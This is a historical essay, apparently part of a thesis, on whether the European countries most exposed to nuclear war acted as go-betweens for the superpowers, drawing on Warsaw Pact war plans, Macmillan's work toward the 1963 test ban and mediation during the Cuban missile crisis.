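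Some of the best evidence for that kind of war comes from Warsaw Pact files opened after 1989. The Wilson Center's *Plan of Action of the Czechoslovak People's Army for War Period* (1964) assigns 131 nuclear missiles and bombs to a single front, 41 of them for the first strike. Czechoslovak and Soviet troops were to cross southern Germany and the Rhine, reach eastern France on the seventh or eighth day and then head for Lyon. The planners wanted hospital beds for 10,000 to 12,000 sick and wounded troops in the first two days and made no estimate of civilian deaths. Historians found the plan in Prague, but the Soviet General Staff had written it in Russian. The Parallel History Project's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe Published* (2000) points out that the planners assumed NATO would strike first, and that the papers contain no evidence that Moscow intended to start a war.

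Poland's position was possibly the worst. In a 1979 Warsaw Pact war game, 43 Polish cities were targets and more than two million Poles died, according to DW's *Secret Files Reveal Potential Horror of Cold War Armageddon* (2005). On the game's map, as The Independent described it, NATO strikes cut Poland in two to stop Soviet reinforcements from moving west, while Britain and France seemed to escape unharmed. The Polish government that released these papers was hostile to the former communists and had political reasons to release them. A war game also records what officers rehearsed, which may differ from what their leaders would have ordered. But the game fits the Czechoslovak plan. A Polish historian told DW that Poland had not been sovereign and that others had forced such decisions on it.

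Even a limited nuclear war would have been a disaster for Germans. In *Limited Nuclear War in East and West Germany*, Arkin, von Hippel and Levi (1982) considered a war in which each side attacked only the other's nuclear forces in the two German states, with one 200-kiloton warhead for each of 171 airbases, missile sites and storage depots. They left out headquarters, radars and air defences to keep the attack as small as they thought plausible. They estimated that about 10 million of the two states' 76 million people would die and about as many would be seriously injured. They did not expect such a war to stay limited, because each side would hurry to use its weapons before losing them.

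NATO's smaller members had a general idea of this too. *Exercise Sidestep, 1959*, from University of Toronto Libraries, describes the alliance's council rehearsing the release of an atomic strike force and the secretary general, Paul-Henri Spaak, raising the problem of refugees. Canada's delegation noticed that military commands took the use of atomic weapons more or less for granted.

### Dragged in or left behind

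A weaker ally may fear both entrapment, in which its protector drags it into a war it does not want, and abandonment, in which the protector stays out when the ally is attacked. In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that reducing one fear tends to increase the other. An ally that fears entrapment may keep its distance from its protector or make friendly approaches to the adversary, but this gives the protector less reason to defend it. An ally that fears abandonment stays close to its protector and loses the ability to restrain it.

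A government whose territory would be the battlefield has more to lose if its protector acts recklessly or makes a separate peace, so both fears grow with exposure. We therefore cannot infer from a government's exposure whether it wanted Washington and Moscow to talk.

Adenauer mostly feared abandonment. Cameron writes that Adenauer saw unilaterally giving up the nuclear option as a first step towards neutrality imposed by the superpowers. He had some reason to worry, because by mid-1961 Kennedy was considering a deal in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and Bonn would renounce nuclear weapons. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* adds that Adenauer thought Bonn would lose its influence on détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, if it was excluded from the "atomic club". He was furious when Washington supplied Polaris missiles to Britain in 1962 but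 not to West Germany. He wanted a say in any settlement, and a broker between the superpowers might have arranged one without him.

He still accepted the 1963 test ban, partly because West Germany depended on the United States. In return, Washington agreed to keep a sizeable force in Germany more or less permanently. McNamara privately assured him that the West's growing military power had made the treaty possible, and said both countries should continue to expand their forces. The exposed ally thus tolerated a superpower agreement in exchange for more deterrence.

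Charles de Gaulle, the French president from 1959 to 1969, distrusted American protection more deeply and drew a different conclusion. In 1961 he asked Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The question was fair, since Richard Nixon reflected in private in 1972 that "no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn" (quoted in Cameron). De Gaulle built a French nuclear force and left the seat that the superpowers had set aside for France in the Geneva disarmament talks empty. He was willing to deal with Moscow, which he visited in 1966, but on behalf of France rather than as a broker.

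British leaders more often pushed for talks. In May 1953 Winston Churchill called for a meeting of the great powers' leaders. Eisenhower resisted the idea, and it alarmed Adenauer, who feared a bargain over Germany. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957, went further in the diplomacy that led to the test ban. Yet in a war, armies would probably have fought their way across West Germany, not Britain. Britain also had its own bombs and had recently been a great power, and either fact could explain why its leaders expected to take part in talks. In February 1955, a month before Strath reported, Churchill's government announced that it would build a hydrogen bomb, so the same fear led Britain both to arm and to seek talks.

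West Germany offers a cleaner comparison, because its two main parties were equally exposed to war, so exposure cannot explain their differences. While Adenauer sought firmer deterrence, the Social Democrats campaigned against nuclear arms and in 1959 proposed a zone in central Europe from which foreign troops would withdraw. They dropped the plan the following year and accepted NATO. Willy Brandt, the Social Democrat who later sought reconciliation with the East, did so as a loyal NATO ally. AICGS's *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation* (2020) even treats West Germany's part in NATO's nuclear planning as a precondition of his policy.

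Poland also tried to mediate. In 1957 its foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed banning nuclear weapons from Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states. Moscow supported him. Washington and Bonn refused because NATO relied on nuclear weapons in West Germany to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. Poland had as strong a motive to mediate as any country in Europe, but Western governments had little reason to see a Soviet ally's proposal as independent of Moscow, and the plan offered them nothing they needed.

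### A war confined to Europe

In October 1981 a newspaper editor asked Ronald Reagan whether a nuclear exchange could stay limited. Reagan replied that he could imagine both sides using tactical weapons against troops in the field without either major power "pushing the button". For Europeans this meant both entrapment and abandonment, since they would suffer the war and the superpowers would escape it. After an outcry in the European press, Reagan declared that the United States would never fight a nuclear war at Europe's expense and that no aggressor should expect to keep one within Europe. Leonid Brezhnev took the opportunity to say that only someone who had decided to commit suicide would start a nuclear war hoping to win it.

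The peace movement predated the remark. Six days earlier, about a quarter of a million people had demonstrated in Bonn against NATO's decision of December 1979 to station new American missiles in western Europe while offering Moscow talks about them. Demonstrations in London, Rome, Brussels and Paris followed within days of the uproar. Cameron credits the protests in Europe and America with part of Reagan's later turn towards engaging the Soviet leadership. But the protesters were citizens of allied countries putting pressure on their own side rather than carrying terms between two rivals. They also failed to stop the missiles, which began to arrive in late 1983.

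The quarrel over a limited war also exposes a weakness in the battlefield argument, which depends on the superpowers fearing the same war that threatened Europe. If a war could be confined to Europe, the superpowers had less to fear from it and Europeans had more reason to prevent it. Their fears coincided only if any war in Europe would spread to American and Soviet territory. NATO governments therefore wanted American missiles in Europe partly to make escalation more credible. For countries likely to become the battlefield, that makes sense only if their governments feared that a war would otherwise be confined to Europe.

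### The Palme Commission

Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister then in opposition, assembled a commission on disarmament in 1980. Its members included Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's former secretary of state, and Georgy Arbatov, who directed Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Egon Bahr, the West German Social Democrat who had designed much of Brandt's eastern policy, also joined, as did politicians and diplomats from Poland, India, Mexico, Nigeria and other countries. In *Common Security* (1982), the commission argued that in the nuclear age neither side could make itself safe at the other's expense, so each had to seek security together with its adversary. As a first step, it proposed removing battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip 150 kilometres deep on either side of the border between the blocs.

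When Palme returned to office that autumn, his government asked NATO and Warsaw Pact members what they thought of the zone. Moscow was in favour but wanted it wider, while Washington and Bonn rejected it. Although Sweden was neutral and close to the likely fighting, and a former American secretary of state had helped write the terms, Sweden could not get the Western side to negotiate.

The commission's ideas may have had more effect in Moscow. In February 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told the Soviet Communist Party's congress that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. Arbatov, by then one of his advisers, later wrote that working with Palme had considerably influenced his thinking. The political scientists Thomas Risse-Kappen and Matthew Evangelista have traced similar ideas through networks of western European Social Democrats, peace researchers and Soviet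 institutes. Scholars use the term "epistemic community" for such a network, in which experts from several countries share a diagnosis and bring it to their governments.

The similar wording does not prove influence, since Soviet leaders could have reached the same conclusion without the commission. By Danilevich's account, the Soviet General Staff had come to think nuclear use catastrophic by 1981, a year before the commission reported. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain Gorbachev's retreat mainly by economic decline, which made the rivalry too expensive. Arbatov had also been advising Soviet leaders since Brezhnev's time without producing such a change. The commission probably gave a leader who already wanted to cut costs a respectable argument for trusting the other side, and would have achieved little with a leader who did not. Even on this reading,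 Palme changed what one rival believed, which may be as useful as carrying messages.

### Neutral hosts and distant go-betweens

The superpowers most often met in the neutral countries. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev talked in Vienna in 1961, and Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty there in 1979. The first SALT negotiations alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, and Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva. Switzerland also represented American interests in Cuba from 1961, which let its diplomats pass messages to Havana. Finland hosted the opening and the close of the Helsinki conference on European security.

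Neutrality explains these roles better than exposure does, because the neutral countries were exposed too. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* reports Soviet plans for nuclear strikes on Vienna. In the Czechoslovak plan of 1964, the front's southern boundary followed the northern borders of Austria and Switzerland. If Austria was still neutral on the third day, a Soviet division could leave Hungary to join the attack on West Germany, so Moscow had a military as well as a diplomatic interest in Austrian neutrality. West Germany was at least as exposed as Austria but hosted no superpower summit, so exposure cannot explain why Vienna was acceptable.

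However, although their neutrality made them acceptable to both sides, neutral hosts usually did little beyond hosting. Zartman and Touval would call them communicators at most, since they seldom proposed terms for a nuclear arms agreement and could not reward or punish either side.

Several intermediaries came from outside Europe. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the membership of a new disarmament committee, which began work in Geneva in March 1962, they added eight countries from neither bloc to the five each had chosen from its own. Sweden was the only European country among the eight, and the others were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). No plausible plan for a Soviet–American war put the main battle in any of these seven, although fallout from nuclear tests drifted over all of them. Cameron lists India and Sweden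 among the countries that McNamara thought might build a bomb, so even the superpowers' suspicions did not disqualify a country as an intermediary.

In April 1962 the eight proposed a way around the dispute over inspections to verify a test ban. Existing seismic stations would report suspicious tremors to an international commission of scientists, and a government could invite the commission to inspect the site. Both superpowers accepted the proposal as a basis for discussion but interpreted it differently. The Americans wanted inspections to be obligatory, while the Soviets wanted them to depend on an invitation. Both could accept the text because it was ambiguous, so it did not settle the dispute, and the eight had no means of pressing either side to give way. Still, they drafted terms much as a European broker might have, although their countries were not the likely battlefield.

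Exposure could bring leverage when it came from something a superpower needed. West Germany was to host many of the missiles NATO had decided on in 1979. This made it a more important target, but it also meant that Washington could not deploy them there without Bonn's consent. In the summer of 1980 Helmut Schmidt, the chancellor who had helped bring about that decision, went to Moscow. Brezhnev dropped his demand that NATO first give up its plans, and preliminary talks on the missiles opened in Geneva that autumn. Carter had warned Schmidt by letter before the trip not to offer a freeze, so Washington was far from entrusting its case to him. But Moscow had reason to listen to a leader who could still affect whether the missiles arrived. Poland was as exposed as West Germany but had no comparable leverage over the United States and, as a member of the Soviet bloc, little over the Soviet Union.

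## How much did fear explain Britain's part in the 1963 test ban?

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, spent five years trying to get Washington and Moscow to agree to a treaty against nuclear tests. His campaign is the clearest example of a European government working between the two superpowers, although Britain was an American ally and had its own nuclear weapons to test. Public alarm about the tests themselves, whose fallout was already drifting across borders, helped him.

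### Fallout

On 28 February 1954, Greenwich time, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. Its makers had expected a yield of about 8 megatons, but it reached 15, the equivalent of a thousand Hiroshima bombs. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) includes an American military analysis from that May, which found that such a weapon could contaminate about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death.

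Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied any danger to health, though its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90 in food. An official American study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the 1950s may have killed more than 11,000 people. That is a tiny fraction of the deaths projected in the secret estimates for a war, but fallout from testing could kill people without one.

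Fallout affected governments largely through public opinion. Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council in May 1954 that everybody thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought a halt to testing would put pressure on the Russians. In March 1958 Moscow put the same pressure on Washington by announcing that it would stop testing on its own. Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev then agreed to sponsor a conference of scientists in Geneva on how to detect tests. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 31 October the three governments opened talks on a treaty, and all three suspended their tests.

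Macmillan had asked for American information on nuclear weapons design, and Eisenhower agreed to supply it partly to make sure that Britain joined the halt in testing. Macmillan could therefore campaign against testing with less risk to the British bomb than his speeches might suggest.

### Moscow and Paris

The Geneva talks soon stalled over inspections. Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets wanted a veto over each visit.

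Macmillan went to Moscow in February 1959, during a crisis over Berlin, and discussed inspections with Khrushchev. By his own later account, he casually mentioned various numbers of inspections a year, from twelve down to three, to illustrate an argument. In May Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower that if the two sides fixed a number of inspections in advance, nobody would need to vote on them, and that the number need not be large. The timing suggests that Macmillan had given him the idea. A quota was useful because it offered a way around the veto. But Khrushchev afterwards treated Macmillan's remark as a British proposal, so Macmillan had also given him a very low number to hold out for.

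Macmillan then tried to keep Washington from settling for less than a full ban. John McCone, the new head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to ban atmospheric tests and continue testing underground. When Macmillan visited Washington in March 1959, he argued that permitting any tests would leave a loophole for countries that wanted a first bomb. Yet on 13 April Eisenhower, now with Macmillan's support, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests much like McCone's. Khrushchev rejected it, saying he wanted a full ban. The 1963 treaty was closer to the plan of McCone, who wanted to go on testing, than to Macmillan's.

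Early in 1960 the Americans proposed to ban all tests except small underground ones. Moscow agreed, provided that the small ones also stopped while scientists studied how to detect them. The Pentagon and McCone objected, and Macmillan flew to Washington to argue for acceptance. Eisenhower accepted a one-year halt. Burr and Montford judge that Macmillan's support may not have decided the matter but made an outright refusal harder.

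This left the length of the halt and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. Even without the shootdown, the summit might not have produced a treaty, because the leaders would have had only a few days to agree on the number of inspections. American officials were settling on about 20 a year that month, and Moscow offered three in July.

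### How many inspections?

The dispute over numbers lasted three more years. The Western figures below are those of both the United States and Britain, which negotiated together.

| Date | Western figure per year | Soviet figure per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
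| July 1963 | Inspections dropped, with underground tests left out | None |

Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle at five in January 1963, but Moscow would not move above three.

Macmillan used simple odds to argue that these differences were small. He assumed that Soviet territory produced about 25 unexplained tremors a year. If one was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would give them a 28 percent chance of going to the right place, five visits 20 percent and three visits 12 percent. He noted that a series of tests would be easier to catch. If five of the 25 tremors were tests, seven visits would reach at least one of them 84 percent of the time and three visits 50 percent, assuming inspectors recognised a test site when they saw one. Three inspections would therefore have deterred a serious testing programme to some extent, but would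 probably have missed a single explosion.

Part of the American demand also rested on a mistake. Air Force analysts concluded from underground tests in 1958 that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva scientists had thought, which meant more tremors to inspect. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the error. Critics of a treaty also argued that a country could muffle an explosion in an underground cavity, which for a 10-kiloton test would have needed a volume of about a million cubic metres. Macmillan complained to Kennedy that a new scientific theory turned up whenever a solution seemed near.

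Khrushchev's refusal had more to do with fear of spying than with odds. He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that Western scientists wanted to bring spies into the country. The American ambassador in Moscow, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his talks of July 1962, thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some grounds for suspicion, because Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting Western observers into the Soviet Union. Fear of nuclear war worked against a treaty here, because a government that expected an American first strike might see three inspectors as more dangerous than a few undetected American tests.

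### Pressing Kennedy

*Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, lists three problems that had troubled the talks before Moscow ended the testing halt on 1 September 1961: doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test, and each side's wish to beat the other in public opinion. On 3 September, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests, with each country using its own instruments to check compliance. Khrushchev refused, and in October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb.

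Kennedy now wanted to prepare for atmospheric tests too, and to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, so Macmillan for once controlled something an American president needed. Macmillan was in no hurry for more tests. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore finds great reluctance in the British archives, with no strong lobbying for tests from the military or the atomic scientists. Macmillan told Kennedy on 20 March 1962 that under their bargain the Americans could use the island, but could not test there without another attempt at a treaty. The State Department's *Tosec 95 to Geneva, March 21* reproduces his message.

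Macmillan got the attempt he wanted. He and Kennedy had written to Khrushchev in February, and in April they issued a joint appeal. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the appeal, the idea appeared in Macmillan's March letter. But he could not change the timetable for the tests. He asked for them to wait until 3 May, and Kennedy authorised them from 25 April, according to the notes to *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*.

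Macmillan was also thinking about who would be blamed if the talks failed. In *Message from Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 9*, he urged a "supreme effort" for a treaty and added that the West must be seen to make it, to win support if the Russians refused. A neutral mediator would have had no reason to prepare one side's case against the other.

His most important intervention came a year later. In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), Macmillan conceded that, strictly speaking, it was Moscow's turn to move, since the West had come down from twenty inspections to seven while the Soviet Union had gone from none to three. He argued for trying anyway, because a ban would stop the contamination of the air, give countries such as Sweden, India and Israel a reason not to build a bomb, and give the world hope. He also wanted the nuclear powers to promise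 not to pass on their weapons and other countries to promise not to accept them. He thought these promises were what would attract Khrushchev. He suggested several ways of restarting talks, including sending a personal emissary such as Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, or the president's brother Robert.

Macmillan admitted that a Soviet refusal would hurt Kennedy politically more than it would hurt him, which helps to explain why he kept pressing Kennedy to make proposals. Kennedy had to get a treaty through the Senate, where conservatives wanted inspections strict enough to catch any cheating. Macmillan, by contrast, was under pressure in the House of Commons to keep seeking an agreement. Hansard's *nuclear tests* for 28 May 1963 shows MPs asking him to try again now that a Pentagon official had spoken of accepting six inspections.

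Kennedy's reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, was cautious. He thought Khrushchev had too many troubles at the time, and he disliked tying a test ban to a second difficult agreement. But he enclosed a draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev. The letter, which the State Department sent to Moscow on 15 April in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), offered to send "very senior representatives" to negotiate directly with Khrushchev. Harriman led the American delegation that went in July.

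### Moscow, July 1963

Like Macmillan, the American writer and editor Norman Cousins acted as a go-between. He had been meeting Khrushchev secretly since 1962 to get past the argument over the number of inspections. Kennedy used some of Cousins's language in his speech of 10 June at American University, where he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev later called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

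On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which would need no inspections. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), American officials gave the partial ban serious attention only after this offer.

Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the minister Macmillan had chosen to represent Britain, met Khrushchev on 15 July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* for that day quotes Harriman's report that Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered before. Both envoys recorded that their governments preferred a full ban but accepted the partial one. Negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

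Once the talks began, Britain had little influence. Hailsham was instructed to follow the American lead. On 17 July Harriman gave Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, a draft clause that he described as purely American because the British had not had time to approve it. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* adds that Hailsham had in fact seen the clause and suggested a change, which Harriman rejected. Hailsham did draft wording on the non-aggression pact for the final communiqué, and Washington thought it about right.

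Harold Evans, Macmillan's former press secretary, considered the treaty a true Macmillan achievement. *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* (Oliver 1997) presents it as the work of two allies who kept a broadly common purpose, despite tensions caused by differing domestic pressures and ideas of how best to win the Cold War. The documents support Oliver's account. Macmillan kept the subject alive when Eisenhower's and Kennedy's advisers wanted to drop it, and he proposed the mission that produced the treaty. As an ally he had influence in Washington, but he had hardly any in Moscow, because he could not offer Khrushchev anything Kennedy had not approved and Khrushchev regarded British scientists as spies.

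Macmillan's motives are hard to separate. He had been defence minister when Strath's group worked out what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain, and he wrote to Kennedy of peace resting on a "balance of horror". But the gains he listed in March 1963 were cleaner air, fewer nuclear powers and an easing of tension. He did not mention Britain's exposure to attack. Fear of war probably made him feel the urgency, while the arguments he thought would persuade others were about fallout and Germany.

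### Three explanations of the result

One explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into an agreement. Burr and Montford write that it increased both sides' interest in a test ban, and by the end of the year Khrushchev had accepted inspections again after refusing them for a year. But he would allow no more than three, and he kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963, although Washington and London had offered him one in August 1962, before the crisis.

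Fear of war also explains little of the treaty's content. The treaty removed no weapons and did not make a surprise attack harder. The American chiefs of staff agreed to it on condition that the government ran an aggressive programme of underground tests, kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to test in the atmosphere again and improved its monitoring. The Cuban missile crisis may have made Kennedy more willing to give his June speech and Khrushchev more willing to welcome it.

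Fallout explains the treaty's text much better. The treaty bans explosions in the air and under water, which spread most of the fallout, and any other explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the signatories' stated aim of ending the "contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". Fallout explains the ban on tests in outer space and the treaty's date less well. The public had been alarmed since 1954, yet in 1961 Khrushchev exploded his largest bomb although the United Nations General Assembly had urged him not to. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. By 1963 both had fresh results to study, and Macmillan reckoned that evaluating one series and preparing the next took two years or more.

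Marc Trachtenberg offers a third explanation in *A Constructed Peace*. He argues that both superpowers could accept the division of Europe and that the danger of war came from the German question, above all the prospect of West German nuclear weapons. In his view, the test ban was part of a wider 1963 settlement that combined the unwritten understanding about Berlin and Bonn with the American commitment to keep troops in West Germany.

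Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons accounts for two features of the treaty that fallout leaves unexplained. The treaty was open to every state, including those that had never tested, and its members promised not to help anyone else carry out a forbidden test. This concern also fits Macmillan's letter, which called an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons "the real key to the German problem". West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make them, which *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) describes as a condition of joining NATO. Macmillan worried that a future German leader could denounce such promises as a new Treaty of Versailles, imposed on a weak country. That would be harder to do if Germany had made the promise alongside many other states.

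The Moscow talks give this explanation less support. Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, reported on 18 July that Khrushchev and Gromyko had several times brushed aside the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, and saw the treaty as useful for that because fallout was such an emotional subject in poorer countries. But his telegram can also be read the other way, because Harriman himself wanted to drop the subject. The Soviets would probably respond by raising the planned NATO nuclear fleet, in which West Germany would have had a share, and he would have had to retreat.

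Moscow also got nothing in writing about Germany. Harriman and Hailsham put off the non-aggression pact, and the treaty did not bar Washington from sharing its bombs with allies. A tacit bargain leaves little evidence in a treaty's text, so Trachtenberg's case has to rest on the wider diplomacy and on what followed. The Berlin crisis did not return, and West Germany built no bomb. Both outcomes fit his account, but they would also fit an easing of tension without any bargain.

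All three explanations involve something both superpowers wanted to avoid. Fallout best explains what the treaty banned. The German settlement explains why the superpowers wanted other countries to join, and may explain part of Moscow's interest. Cuba helps explain the timing and the mood. None of them alone explains why the two sides could agree on as much as they did but no more.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

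The line between open-air and underground tests followed what each side could detect from outside. When a bomb exploded in the open air, its debris drifted across borders, where it harmed people and the other side could collect it as evidence of the test. American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet explosion of September 1961 almost at once. An underground test kept most of its debris in the ground, so it did less harm abroad and was easier to hide.

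Khrushchev refused to accept inspectors, and the Senate would not approve a full ban without them. McNamara thought even an imperfect full ban would be less risky for the United States than none, but the chiefs of staff feared secret tests and could have defeated it by testifying against it. McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the Americans keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The partial ban therefore restricted weapons designers on both sides relatively little, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

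A test ban was what Stein calls a dilemma of common interests, since each side would have liked to test while the other refrained. Each superpower could already detect cheating in the atmosphere, but a broker would have had to supply the means of detecting it underground, and Britain could not. Macmillan told Kennedy in March 1962 that Khrushchev appeared to object even to inspection teams made up entirely of neutrals.

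## Did European go-betweens achieve most when fear was highest?

Macmillan's treaty came nine months after the United States and the Soviet Union had come closest to nuclear war. If fear made the superpowers accept go-betweens, European governments should have achieved most when tension was high.

"Fear" can mean dread of what a nuclear war would do or an expectation that one will come soon. In the invented example of two racing powers, the loss of 100 represents the dread and p represents the expectation. The dread persisted when relations improved. Brezhnev's hand trembled over a dummy launch in 1972, the year he signed the first SALT agreements. The expectation of war varied much more. It was high on both sides in October 1962, had fallen by about 1970, and may have risen again in Moscow in the autumn of 1983.

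### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy debated in secret with a small group of advisers and on 20 October chose a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade was legally an act of war.

No European government took part in that decision. Ormsby Gore (1962), the British ambassador in Washington, reported that Kennedy had asked him to come to the White House unseen on 21 October and had told him that nobody else outside the American government knew. The National Security Archive calls him the first senior foreign diplomat to hear of the missiles. But U Thant, the Burmese acting secretary-general of the United Nations, had learned of them from his military adviser a day earlier, according to Catterall (2014) in *Modifying "a very dangerous message"*. Macmillan got official word late that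 evening. He doubted that a blockade would work and wondered aloud whether Kennedy should have given Khrushchev a private ultimatum instead, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 29*. He thought it impossible to change Kennedy's mind, so he did not try.

Britain then received something close to an invitation to mediate. On 24 October, the day the blockade took effect, Yevgeny Ivanov, a Soviet naval attaché and spy in London, spoke to Stephen Ward, an osteopath with well-connected patients. Ivanov said that neither superpower could compromise and that Moscow looked to Britain as its "one hope of conciliation". Ward told the Foreign Office. The two men also asked a peer, Lord Arran, to persuade the government to call a summit, which they said Khrushchev would attend. *Cuban missile crisis* (Harley, 2022) bases this account on files of MI5, the British security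 service. Arran passed the request on, but told MI5 he thought Moscow was trying to "drive a wedge" between Britain and the United States. The approach was public by the following June, when a newspaper printed Arran's correspondence with Lord Home, the foreign secretary (NZPA-Reuter, *Ivanov Pressed Summit Talks*, 1963).

Khrushchev may not have authorised Ivanov's offer, but the Polish ambassador made a similar suggestion to Home on the same day. Home replied that if the two protagonists wanted a conference, one of them should propose it. The British had good reasons to hold back, since a conference might have dragged on while Soviet crews finished the missile sites, and it would have opened Berlin to negotiation. When the leader of the opposition urged Macmillan to intervene himself, Macmillan answered that the United Nations was the better instrument. He kept a conference of his own as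 a last resort.

Home had told the UN General Assembly only a month earlier that the first exchange in a nuclear war would kill more than 300 million people within days. Britain was badly exposed and its foreign secretary understood the danger, yet it turned down the role of broker when, by the battlefield argument, it should have accepted. As an American ally, it suspected that the offer was a trap.

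### The go-between both sides used

Both superpowers did use U Thant as a go-between. His predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, came from neutral Sweden, but Moscow accused him of serving the West and demanded that three officials share the post of UN Secretary-General, one of them from the communist countries. U Thant came from one of the non-aligned countries, whose votes both superpowers wanted.

On 24 October, with dozens of those countries urging him to act, he asked Khrushchev to suspend arms shipments to Cuba and Kennedy to suspend the blockade for two to three weeks. Macmillan told Kennedy that this was "a very dangerous message", because it would have left the missiles in place without inspection. American officials had the same objection.

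Kennedy nevertheless found a use for U Thant. Late that night he said he wanted to give the Soviets a way to stop their ships "without looking like they completely crawled down". Dorn and Pauk (2009) report in *Unsung Mediator* that Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, got U Thant out of bed to ask whether he would make a new appeal. The next morning Stevenson handed him a typed page with four points for Khrushchev. U Thant sent them that afternoon, almost word for word, as his own proposal. On 26 October Khrushchev agreed to keep his ships out of the interception area for the time being.

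This was a smaller concession than it looked. Most of the ships carrying weapons had already turned back, and in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan*, Kennedy says that Khrushchev "isn't giving us very much", since he had no ships in the area anyway. Yet it was easier for Khrushchev to accept the idea from the UN than from Kennedy. U Thant had also suggested publicly on 24 October that Moscow might withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. This exchange became the public part of the settlement. Historians suspect that a Soviet official may have given U Thant the idea. If so, each superpower used him to put forward a proposal it did not want to make itself.

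Catterall thinks Dorn and Pauk give U Thant too much credit and the British too little. Patrick Dean, the British ambassador to the UN, repeatedly pressed U Thant to include inspection and removal of the missiles. On 27 October, on Home's instructions, he suggested that U Thant fly to Cuba with inspectors, and U Thant went three days later. But Dean was helping to make a mediator's proposals acceptable to Washington, where Dean Rusk had already suggested UN observers on 22 October. Fidel Castro refused the inspections, so American warships instead sailed close to the departing Soviet vessels to see the missiles on board.

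On 26 October Macmillan offered to help the Russians save face by immobilising the sixty Thor nuclear missiles in England while a conference took place. Kennedy said he would pass the idea on, but did not want "too many dismantlings". Twigg and Scott (2000) found that the Thors played no diplomatic part in the crisis. Macmillan did get Kennedy to promise to speak to him before doing anything drastic.

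### Two men in a room

On the evening of 27 October, after the Soviets had shot down an American plane over Cuba, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, asked to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. In *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, Dobrynin (1962) reported Kennedy as saying that if the Americans bombed the missile sites, Moscow would surely respond "somewhere in Europe", and millions of Americans and Russians would die in the war that followed. Kennedy repeated the public offer to promise not to invade Cuba. Privately, he added that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within four or five months. He asked for an answer the next day and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct line to the White House.

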